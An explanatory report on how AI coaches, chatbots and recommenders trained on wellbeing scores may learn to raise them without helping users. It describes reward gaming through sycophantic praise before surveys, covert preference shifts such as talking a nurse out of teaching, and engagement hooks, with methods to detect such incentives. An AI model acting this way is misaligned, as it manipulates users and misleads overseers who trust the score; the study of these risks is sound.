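# Manipulation Incentives in AI Systems Trained to Optimize User Wellbeing

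## What training on wellbeing means and what counts as manipulation

Some recommenders, chatbots and coaching tools are trained to make their users more satisfied, happy or well, usually as measured by users' own reports. Interest in such systems comes largely from dissatisfaction with older targets such as clicks and momentary approval. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbots trained on approval drift towards telling people what they want to hear, and they ask providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing. But a wellbeing score can rise without anyone's life getting better. A system might flatter people into giving higher ratings, or change what they want so that they are easier to satisfy, and training on the score also rewards these tactics. Researchers who study manipulation incentives try to determine when this happens,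 how to detect it and how to prevent it.

### A coach and its weekly score

Suppose a company builds a coaching assistant. Every Sunday the assistant asks each user how satisfied they are with their life, from 0 to 10, and the answer becomes its reward for that week, the number that training tries to maximize. One user is a nurse on permanent night shifts who has lost touch with friends and wants to retrain as a teacher. This Sunday the nurse answers 5.

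The answer is the coach's wellbeing measure, the number that stands for how well the user is doing. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the thing that matters. The coach improves by reinforcement learning, which is roughly trial and error with a score. Each week it has some information about the nurse (past messages, past answers), it does something (asks a question, suggests an exercise, offers praise), and a reward comes back. The rule that leads from the information to the action is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. If r₁ is the score in week 1, r₂ the score in week 2 and so on, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

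r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

where H is the horizon, meaning how far ahead the rewards that count in training reach. With H = 1 only the coming Sunday matters. With H = 52 the coach can gain from something it does in January that pays off in the autumn.

*VITA* (2023) describes a robotic wellbeing coach of roughly this kind. Researchers at the University of Cambridge trained it by reinforcement learning, first on 5.5 hours of recorded sessions with a human coach and then on live conversations with each user. Its policy took in eleven numbers about the conversation and chose among three moves: summarize what the user said, ask a follow-up question, or ask for a new episode from the user's life. The reward was the sum of how positive the user's face looked, compared with that person's baseline, and how long the user spoke. Both measures are related to wellbeing, but neither measures it directly. With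 only three moves, the policy had few ways to raise its reward without improving wellbeing, but a policy that chooses every word of a conversation has far more.

A recommender system, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees next, fits the same description. Its action is showing an item, and its reward is usually a click or time spent watching. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that such systems mostly infer what people like from what they do and seldom ask them.

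Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The coach's training differs from the usual set-up in an important way, because the person giving the rating has been talking to the coach all week.

### Three ways the score can rise

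Say the nurse's answer goes from 5 to 8 over a few months. There are three quite different stories that could explain it.

1. The nurse's life improves. The coach helps with an application for teacher training, and the nurse starts seeing friends again.
2. The report is distorted. The coach offers warm praise just before the question, or lets slip that a high number would be nice to see. Life is as it was.
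3. The nurse changes into someone easier to satisfy. The coach gradually talks the nurse out of wanting to teach and into expecting less from friendship. The 8 is sincere, but it measures the same life against lower standards.

Distorted reports are the most familiar problem because they already affect ordinary chatbots. Feedback gaming means getting undeserved good ratings from users, and its best-known form is sycophancy, which is unjustified agreement with the user or praise of them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so training on such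 ratings rewards sycophancy.

Users can also give useful work low ratings. In *Substance over Style* (2025), a comparison of several coaching agents, users were less satisfied when an agent explored why they had their goals. Some users ranked the agent low even though they said they liked those questions. One of them was glad that it addressed the stressful job and not just the bad sleep the job caused. This is a correlation, and other faults in that agent may explain part of it. Still, one would expect this pattern if good coaching is sometimes unpleasant.

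The third story involves a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that results from interacting with the system. People's stated views can be easy to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite an experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' answers, and many participants then changed their views to match the false record. But a good coach shifts preferences too. The coach in *GROW* (2026), a conversational system for students, draws on a form of therapy that encourages people to accept difficult experiences, and it may help a struggling student replace a plan with smaller steps closer to the student's values. On a chart of weekly scores, this help could look just like talking the nurse out of teaching. Ashton and Franklin conclude that one cannot know whether such a system is doing a good job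 or has altered its users' preferences so that it appears to.

The horizon affects which of the three stories training favours. The scores below are invented, but they show how.

| What the coach does | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the nurse to apply for teacher training | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| Praises the nurse just before each survey | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 25 |
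| Talks the nurse out of wanting to teach | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 29 |

With a horizon of one week, praise scores highest. With four weeks, honest pressure overtakes praise, as Anderson and colleagues hope it will when they ask developers to reward delayed outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards goals. But a longer horizon also gives a slow preference shift time to take effect, and in the table that shift scores highest. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) warns that long-horizon training gives a recommender a direct incentive to make its users' preferences easier to satisfy. The ranking in the table is not guaranteed. If the nurse's ambition is hard to shift, helping with the application may well be the coach's best policy at any long horizon.

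### Russell's argument

The best-known version of this worry is about social media, and comes from *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a recommender rewarded for clicks can do better by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict than by showing them what they already like. He suggests that this favours extreme political views, since people who hold them tend to click more predictably. In the passage that prompted Ashton and Franklin's work, the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which in this case is the user's mind.

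An AI system can learn to manipulate users without anyone at the company intending it. Training reinforces whatever raises the total score, regardless of how it does so. A designer who has never thought about political extremism can end up with a policy that promotes it because policies that did so scored higher. Replacing clicks with a measure of wellbeing does not remove the problem. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Stuart Russell called it a failure mode of any system that tries to satisfy human preferences, since one way to satisfy preferences is to change them into ones that are already satisfied.

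The argument shows what a capable enough optimizer would find if its horizon were long enough and people were that malleable. Russell also says that algorithms have already learned to manipulate people, but he bases this claim on mathematical models and concedes that social media companies hold the data that could settle it. A sceptic can reasonably reply that showing people things they already like produces such large gains that any extra gain from changing them would be too small to detect. Many recommenders also optimize for little more than the next click, but engineers repeatedly retrain and tune them and keep the versions that do best for the business, so the company's process may supply the long horizon that the algorithm lacks.

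Russell does not think all preference change is bad. Reading a newspaper or going to university changes what people want. He says he has no good rule for distinguishing these changes from brainwashing.

### Influence, incentive, intent and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of four terms that are useful to distinguish. The coach influences the nurse whenever the nurse thinks, feels or acts differently because of it, and a coach with no influence would be useless. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises and is meant to change what students believe.

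A training set-up creates an influence incentive when changing the user would raise the reward, and researchers have formal tests for this. A system with such an incentive may never act on it, because it lacks the data, training or capacity, or because training settled on another reasonably good policy. Intent requires more than an incentive. Under the definition Carroll and colleagues adopt, a system intends an effect when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves its objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and they leave responsibility with the designers.

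The definition of manipulation is contested. Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and explain what is hard about each, without settling on a definition. In the nurse example, the coach gradually asks less about teaching and more about the good moments in nursing. Over those three months, the nurse's ambition to teach fades and the wellbeing scores rise.

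There was an incentive to manipulate if the horizon covers those three months and the fading ambition raised the scores. But manipulation doesn't require an incentive. Language models learn from novels and web pages full of manipulative people, and a coach could have learned to manipulate from that text without being rewarded for it.

Intent is harder to establish. One test is whether the coach would still avoid the subject if the subject no longer affected the score. If it would stop, the avoidance looks like part of a plan. Calling the behaviour manipulation seems too harsh if the coach merely happened on it once while trying things out. There is no agreed way to measure intent, especially in a language model, whose picture of the world cannot be inspected.

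Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and one who knows and does not agree is being coerced. It is less clear whether the nurse would have to know that the Sunday answer trains the coach, that the questions about teaching have become rarer, or why they have. Asking the nurse directly is not a reliable test, since people tend to say yes when asked whether a system influenced them.

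To judge whether the nurse was harmed, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The nurse might have given up on teaching anyway, or become a teacher and hated it. We also have to decide whether a contented nurse is worse off than a striving one, which is a value judgment that measurement can't settle.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more narrowly, as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. According to the paper, even well-meant manipulation damages a person's ability to decide for reasons of their own, so the definition does not require a bad outcome. If the coach lays out the cost of teacher training and the odds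 of finding a post, it is persuading. If it has learned that the nurse agrees to almost anything after a third night shift in a row, and raises the subject then, it meets the conditions on covertness and weakness.

It may not meet the condition on intention. Susser and colleagues had in mind advertisers and political campaigns that use technology on other people. The coaching company means only to help, and nobody knows what it would take for the coach itself to intend anything. Read strictly, the definition might not count the case Russell describes, in which training produces manipulation that no person planned. The incentive axis is useful here because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

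The philosopher Michael Klenk drops the requirement that the influence be hidden. *Rethinking Manipulation* defends his "indifference view", on which a manipulator is someone who chooses a means of influence for its effect and not to reveal reasons to the other person. This fits a reward-trained coach almost too well, because training selects everything the coach says for its effect on Sunday's number and keeps good reasons only where they happen to work. On this view, nearly all of the coach's conversation is suspect.

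The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence ends. A workable definition for judging a coach is that influence is manipulation when it works covertly or exploits weaknesses in judgement, with intent and harm treated as separate questions. This is close to the definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). That paper distinguishes harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone bypasses another person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which may not follow.

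On this reading, some preference shifts are not manipulation. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and they give weight to meta-preferences, which are a person's preferences about which preferences to have and how they may be changed. If the nurse had said in January, "help me make peace with the job I have", the same three months would look much less like manipulation.

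### Three questions that need different evidence

Whether wellbeing training leads to manipulation is really three questions, and evidence on one of them settles little about the others.

Before training anything, one can often tell whether the incentive exists by examining what the reward depends on, how long the horizon is and what the system can do to people. The incentive very likely exists for the coach.

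To test whether systems learn to act on an incentive to manipulate, researchers need to train systems and observe their behaviour, ideally comparing them with a version trained without the incentive. A manipulative remark from a single model is weak evidence, since the model may have been copying its training text.

Finding out whether users are harmed requires studies that follow them over time and compare them with people who did not use the system. Counting how often a model manipulates is a poor substitute. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, in which a model tried to sway them on public policy, finance or health. The frequency of its manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. They had given the model a hidden goal in its instructions, so the result does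 not show what a coach would learn from its reward. But it does mean that a coach could influence people greatly with few manipulative tactics, or only slightly with many. The Sunday score doesn't measure harm reliably either, because a nurse whom the coach has talked out of teaching can sincerely answer 8.

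## Choosing a measure of wellbeing, and how each can rise without benefit

The coaching company rewards its assistant for one answer every Sunday. It could have picked a measure that is easier to collect, such as the time the nurse spends in the app, or a harder one, such as whether the nurse is teaching a year later. Easier measures provide a lot of data immediately, but they are only loosely connected to how someone's life is going. Harder ones come closer to what matters, but they are slow and sparse, and many things besides the assistant affect them.

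### Clicks and time spent

Clicks, session length and return visits cost almost nothing to collect because the software already records them. They capture what people choose to do in the moment. A company that uses them to measure wellbeing has to assume that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. The main reason to doubt this assumption is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is pleasant now. A system can exploit this tendency by serving things that are hard to stop consuming.

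Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their example is a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. Each user in the model has two selves. System 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive. When an item appeals to System 1, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

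Four numbers determine what happens:

- v, the average value of an item to system 2
- W, what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere
- q, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more
- p, the probability that an item hooks system 1, which the paper calls "moreishness"

A session has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. That lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives

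expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away, so the session length is zero. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| What the platform serves | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Material that holds the user's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
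| Some hooks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More hooks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As many hooks as the user will put up with | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The second and last rows have the same session length, so a platform that observes only session length cannot distinguish a very good change from a very bad one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform varies only the hooks, the content with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit, which is why the last row shows zero. Each extra hook lengthens the session until the user quits "cold turkey". If hooks also make the content more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

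The platform in this model aims to make its users happy but fails because it misreads their behaviour. Their preferences stay fixed throughout, so the harm doesn't depend on changing them. A real system that could also build habits would have more ways to lengthen sessions.

### Thumbs up

A thumbs-up rating is nearly as easy to collect as a click and, unlike a click, records an opinion. It captures whether someone liked an answer just after reading it, before finding out whether the answer was any good, and the easiest way to exploit it is sycophancy.

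*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on the chatbot Claude in conversations that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so got thumbs up at a rate above the baseline. The study also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. The study allows for another reading, that people often want to defer to someone else.

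Experiments give firmer evidence. The final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, 800 people talked for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how the sycophantic group in the third experiment differed from the critical group, on scales from 1 to 7.

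| Participants' answers after the live chat | Difference |
|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's responses | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back to it | +0.61 |

When the chatbot agreed with people instead of criticizing them, they rated it higher but were less willing to make up with someone. In letters to that person, 75% of participants the chatbot had criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less, but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

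These experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite than usual. Outsiders don't know who was right in the real conflicts, and a person who feels less need to apologize is not always mistaken. The sycophantic chatbot still received higher ratings. Anderson and colleagues point to OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that sycophantic models are not rare accidents.

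High ratings are also a poor guide to whether an assistant has influenced anyone. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

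### Satisfaction surveys and what platforms learned from them

Social media companies have been looking for a better measure than clicks for over a decade. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects their experience from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. YouTube was one of the first to change, switching in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users kept coming back.

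Other companies added scores for the quality of a post. Facebook tested these by removing some, mainly penalties on clickbait and on pages stuffed with advertising, for a random group of users. Those users were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years. The long-term value platforms have in mind here is mostly retention, meaning whether people return. Retention is a better sign of benefit than a click, but in the model above a user keeps returning even if the benefit is only slightly more than zero.

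Five of the seven platforms had also started to survey users about single items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Survey answers reflect a moment's thought, and a company can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small minority of users produce most of the clicks. Few people answer, though, so platforms train a second model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. A ranking system that maximizes predicted answers is therefore optimizing a weak proxy for actual answers, which are themselves a proxy for wellbeing.

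Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. It is also hard to get anyone to answer below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube offered mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company that tests many wordings and keeps the one that gets the highest ratings can raise its satisfaction figures without changing the product, and an assistant that writes its own survey questions could learn to do the same.

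What people say they want can differ from what they engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the company's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. On that question, the algorithm's choices scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). For political tweets, the algorithm's choices scored 0.18 lower. Its tweets were also angrier, by 0.47, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24.

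The researchers then re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user had asked for. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and attacks on those opponents stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so the result may not hold for a whole platform. Still, it suggests that people's considered answers are also biased, and that a system trained on them would learn to cater to those biases. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, most of this problem disappeared.

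Questions about life as a whole are also difficult to use because hardly anything a platform does changes the answers. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of a ranking change on wellbeing, polarization and similar outcomes below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An experimenter needs over 6,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 reliably. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to favour meaningful social interaction, and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. These results don't prove that platforms have no effect on wellbeing, since such experiments miss, for example, how ranking affects what people post.

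A personal coach may well have larger effects than a news feed. But if its real effects on wellbeing are similarly small, a policy that shifts how people answer the question by a few tenths of a point will score far higher in training than one that improves their lives a little.

### Mood and memory

Momentary mood is what a person feels now, reported on a quick slider or guessed from the face, as in the Cambridge robot coach. Reporting it takes no memory and little thought, so a system can collect it many times a day. But training on it rewards whatever feels good at the moment of measurement. A coach trained this way would score well by telling a joke just before the slider appears and by avoiding painful subjects.

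Surveys about a longer period are supposed to average out the ups and downs, but a person's current mood can still affect the answers. People asked how satisfied they are with their lives don't review their whole lives, and may partly rely on how they feel at that moment. How much this affects a given question is an empirical matter, and a system that chooses when to ask can learn it by trial and error. Even a small effect is worth exploiting if the system can repeat it every week.

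Memory also biases ratings, because people tend to judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its ending (the peak-end rule) and give too little weight to how long it lasted. A coach could therefore get a good rating for a session that achieved little by ending it warmly. Good therapists also try to end sessions well, so a warm ending alone doesn't show manipulation.

### Regret, progress and validated scales

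A company can ask users later whether they regret a decision or have got closer to a goal. Their answers can reflect consequences that nobody could have known about during the conversation. But these answers are harder to collect and interpret, because many users will have left by then and so much else will have happened that it is hard to tell which conversation made the difference. Both measures can also improve just because users want less. People don't regret missing something they no longer want, and they make progress more easily when their goals are modest. The coach could raise both measures by talking the nurse into smaller ambitions.

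Anderson and colleagues name two questionnaires, both tested by psychologists over many years, as suitable for evaluating assistants. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to rate five statements from 1 to 7, including one about how close their life is to their ideal. The PERMA Profiler measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment separately, which would make it harder to hide a collapse in one area behind a gain in another. Both are more reliable than a single Sunday question, but neither was designed to withstand someone trying to push the score up. If the nurse adopts a lower ideal, the rating for how close the nurse's life is to that ideal can rise without any improvement in the nurse's life.

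Adaptation can also hide a real benefit. People get used to improvements, so a lasting gain can fade from the score while the person is still better off. A system rewarded only while a change feels new would therefore earn the most by delivering benefits in small instalments. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point to a further mismatch between slow changes in wellbeing and fast optimization. They also doubt that standard questionnaires, which psychologists designed to be stable across times and places, suit technologies that change people's circumstances so quickly.

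The most informative trial so far combined ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms and wellbeing into one wellbeing score. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to nine groups, and each person had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. Each of the eight groups had a different version of the AI adviser. The versions differed in their safety instructions, how concrete their suggestions were and whether they had the person's details. The researchers measured wellbeing before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later.

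At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Their wellbeing was no better, however. Immediately after the conversation, their score was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03), and at the follow-up the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and improved wellbeing slightly, but only to the hobby group's level.

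The advice was probably not bad. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit, including on effectiveness. The trial shows how misleading the other measures would have been. A company that counted how often people followed advice would have reported a great success. A coach trained on mood at the end of the session would have learned to change the subject to hobbies. Even asking people whether the advice made them feel better would not have helped much. People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not, but the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies.

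Luettgau and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so their trial can't show whether talking to one helps. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice. Each had only one conversation, with a 2024 model, so the results may not apply to a year of coaching.

### What people do and what happens to them

The most expensive measures don't rely on anyone's opinion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists income and personal health as examples of objective data that an assistant might collect, and wearable devices as a possible source. For the nurse, such data would include hours slept, evenings spent with friends and a place on a teaching course. Praise before the survey doesn't change these outcomes, and lowering the nurse's expectations doesn't by itself secure a place on a course.

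Their weakness is that someone has to decide in advance which outcomes count. A coach rewarded for course places will push the nurse towards teaching even if a month in a classroom would show that to be a mistake. Behaviour cannot simply replace self-report either. As van der Maden and colleagues note, research on how the two relate is limited and inconclusive. A change in behaviour may also have nothing to do with the system. They give the example of a teenager whose diet may have changed because of Instagram or because of a breakup.

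### Adding a second measure

The example of the coach and its Sunday question shows the uses and limits of a second measure. Suppose the coach has time to concentrate on only one of three tactics, and their effects are the invented ones below. The sleep record comes from a wristband and is scaled to be comparable with the other figures.

| Tactic | Nurse's life | Sunday score | Survey at a random time | Sleep record |
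|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives advice on sleeping after night shifts | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Asks the Sunday question just after praise | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuades the nurse to expect less | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

If the Sunday score is the only reward, training selects the third tactic, and the tactic that helps the nurse ranks last. If the coach can use all three at once, it will, and the score will rise by 1.9 while the nurse's life improves by 0.5.

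Now the company adds a survey that somebody else sends at a random time, and rewards the average of the two scores. The reward for praise drops sharply, to 0.3. Persuading the nurse to expect less still earns 0.8, because lower expectations affect the nurse's answers to every survey. A longer and better questionnaire has the same flaw if it asks people to judge their lives by their own standards.

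Averaging the Sunday score with the sleep record works better. Sleep advice now earns 0.5, lowered expectations 0.4 and praise 0.3. If the sleep record has weight w in the reward, lowered expectations earn 0.8 × (1 − w), which falls below 0.5 once w exceeds 0.375. The second measure helps because its errors differ from those of the first.

This holds only while the coach has to choose a single tactic. If it can combine tactics, all three together earn 1.2 when the reward is the average of the two measures, so the coach still does best by using them all. The company might instead reward whichever measure has risen less. All three tactics together then earn 0.5, the same as sleep advice alone, so manipulation adds nothing to the reward. But suppose the coach finds it can improve the sleep record further by getting the nurse to give up evenings with friends. That would make the nurse unhappy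 and lower the Sunday score, so the coach would again gain by persuading the nurse to expect less, to bring the score back up.

The company could also leave the sleep record out of the reward and use it only as a check. Training would then not reward the coach for distorting it. If the score rose by 1.9 while the sleep record rose by 0.5, the gap would be a reason to review the conversations. This protection weakens if the company keeps retraining the coach until the check looks good.

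### A proposal for a wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues propose training an opt-in wellbeing mode on more than one of these measures. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. Each comforting reply is harmless enough, and an ordinary preference model rewards it, but over weeks the replies can keep the user from facing the situation. The proposal includes three kinds of training signal that might detect this pattern, each more expensive than the last.

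1. Markers in single replies that psychological research connects with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to take another person's perspective, or giving emotional support without endorsing the user's view. Researchers would still have to validate them against real outcomes.
2. A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, so that training doesn't have to wait for the outcome.
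3. Direct comparison of whole courses of conversation, with a preference for those that end in less regret or greater clarity. This requires people to report outcomes over time.

Anderson and colleagues also answer four objections. One is that ordinary preference training is the better default, since an assistant that pursues people's long-term good may seem intrusive or moralizing. They reply that they would leave the default alone and add another mode. Another objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to measure. They answer that companies already optimize engagement and retention, which shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effect, and that the new data would be minimal and voluntary. Those limits are a fair response to the privacy concern, but voluntary follow-ups make the noise worse, because the people who answer are unlikely to be typical.

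A third objection is paternalism. They answer that users choose the assistant's role (carrying out requests, thinking along with them or challenging them), get short reasons when it disagrees, and can overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. The last objection is that companies can fix all this through product design, without changing training. They reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against such a design.

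The paper has very little on manipulation. It lists manipulation, alongside unjustified agreement and encouraging escalation, among the failures that training should keep "explicitly bounded", but it gives no method for setting the bound, and the three signals don't provide one. A coach that gently invites the nurse to see the good side of nursing could score well on the markers for single replies. It could also do well in a comparison of whole conversations, because a nurse who has stopped wanting to teach has less to regret.

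The predictive model has the same gap. The paper suggests using it for potential-based shaping, which in effect rewards the coach each week for the change in the predicted final outcome. Over the whole period, these rewards add up to the final value minus the starting value, so they speed up learning without changing which policy is best. If persuading the nurse to expect less was the best policy under the final score, it remains the best policy with shaping.

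The rules for open disagreement would do more. A coach that had to justify its pushback by the user's stated goals could not easily argue against teaching while that was still the nurse's goal. But it could stop bringing up teaching, and a few months later the nurse might state a different goal.

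## Checking whether the training set-up rewards changing the user

Before training anything, the coaching company can check whether its reward gives the coach an incentive to change the nurse. It does this by writing down what affects what and looking for a path from the coach's words, through the nurse's preferences, to the Sunday score. The usual tool is a causal influence diagram, which uses squares for decisions, circles for states of the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dashed arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it makes that decision.

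### Drawing the diagram for the coach

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a square for what the coach says each week and a diamond for each Sunday score that counts in training.
2. Draw circles for what the coach records about the nurse, such as past messages and answers, with dashed arrows into the coach's decisions.
3. Add circles for whatever else about the nurse affects the score, above all what the nurse wants.
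4. Draw an arrow wherever one thing could affect another.
5. Trace every route from a square to a diamond, and decide which of these routes the coach may use.

Step 3 is easy to skip because the system works without it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) shows why it matters with the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Because something outside the records affects what happens next, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable for the user's interests at each step. They draw an arrow from each recommendation to the interests that come after it.

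In the coach's finished diagram, the three ways the score can rise appear as routes, along with a fourth.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Words → nurse's life → score | The nurse applies for teacher training and is happier for it |
| Words → mood on Sunday → score | Praise just before the question lifts the answer |
| Words → what the nurse wants → score | The nurse expects less and is satisfied with less |
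| Words → who keeps using the coach → average score | Users who are hard to please give up, and the average rises |

The company wants the coach to use only the first route. The last route matters if the company judges the coach by its average score across users, and it works even if no individual user changes.

The diagram also shows which routes a new measure would remove. The randomly timed survey from the previous section removes most of the route through Sunday's mood but leaves the route through the nurse's preferences. Those preferences also affect when the nurse goes to bed, so rewarding the sleep record, which looks safer, still leaves a route through them. That route may carry very little influence, but a diagram can't show how much.

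### What a route proves

*Agent Incentives* (Tom Everitt et al., 2021) defines these routes precisely. A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if influencing it is a means of getting reward. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains this by imagining the decision split in two. One choice would be how the coach's words affect the nurse's ambition, and the other would be how they affect everything else. If the first choice would matter for the reward, the coach has an instrumental control incentive over the nurse's ambition.

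Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, put the same idea in terms of expected reward. Let X be the nurse's ambition and U the total reward. Let U[X under d] be the reward if the coach acted as it does now, but the ambition developed as though the coach had done d instead. The coach has an incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that can arise and some alternative d for which

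expected U ≠ expected U[X under d]

In the first section's invented scores, a coach that talked the nurse out of teaching earned 5 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 29. If the coach had said the same things, but the nurse's ambition had stayed as it would have been if the coach had avoided the subject, the score would have stayed at 5 each week, for a total of 20. The coach earned the other 9 points by changing the nurse's ambition.

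Using the diagram doesn't require these numbers. Everitt and his co-authors proved that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a reward. Both parts of the chain are necessary. A chess program would win if its opponent resigned on the first move, but as Carey and colleagues point out, the program can't act on this if none of its moves can make the opponent resign.

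There is no incentive without a chain, provided the diagram is right. A chain makes an incentive possible, but the incentive may be tiny or absent once one fills in the numbers. Since almost anything a coach says could affect what someone wants, an accurate diagram of a coach will nearly always contain the chain. The method is therefore likely to be most useful for comparing designs. *Agent Incentives* describes a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, not for actual clicks. The recommender can still change people's opinions, but it has no incentive to do so, because no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the reward. Path-specific objectives, a family of training methods, extend this idea.

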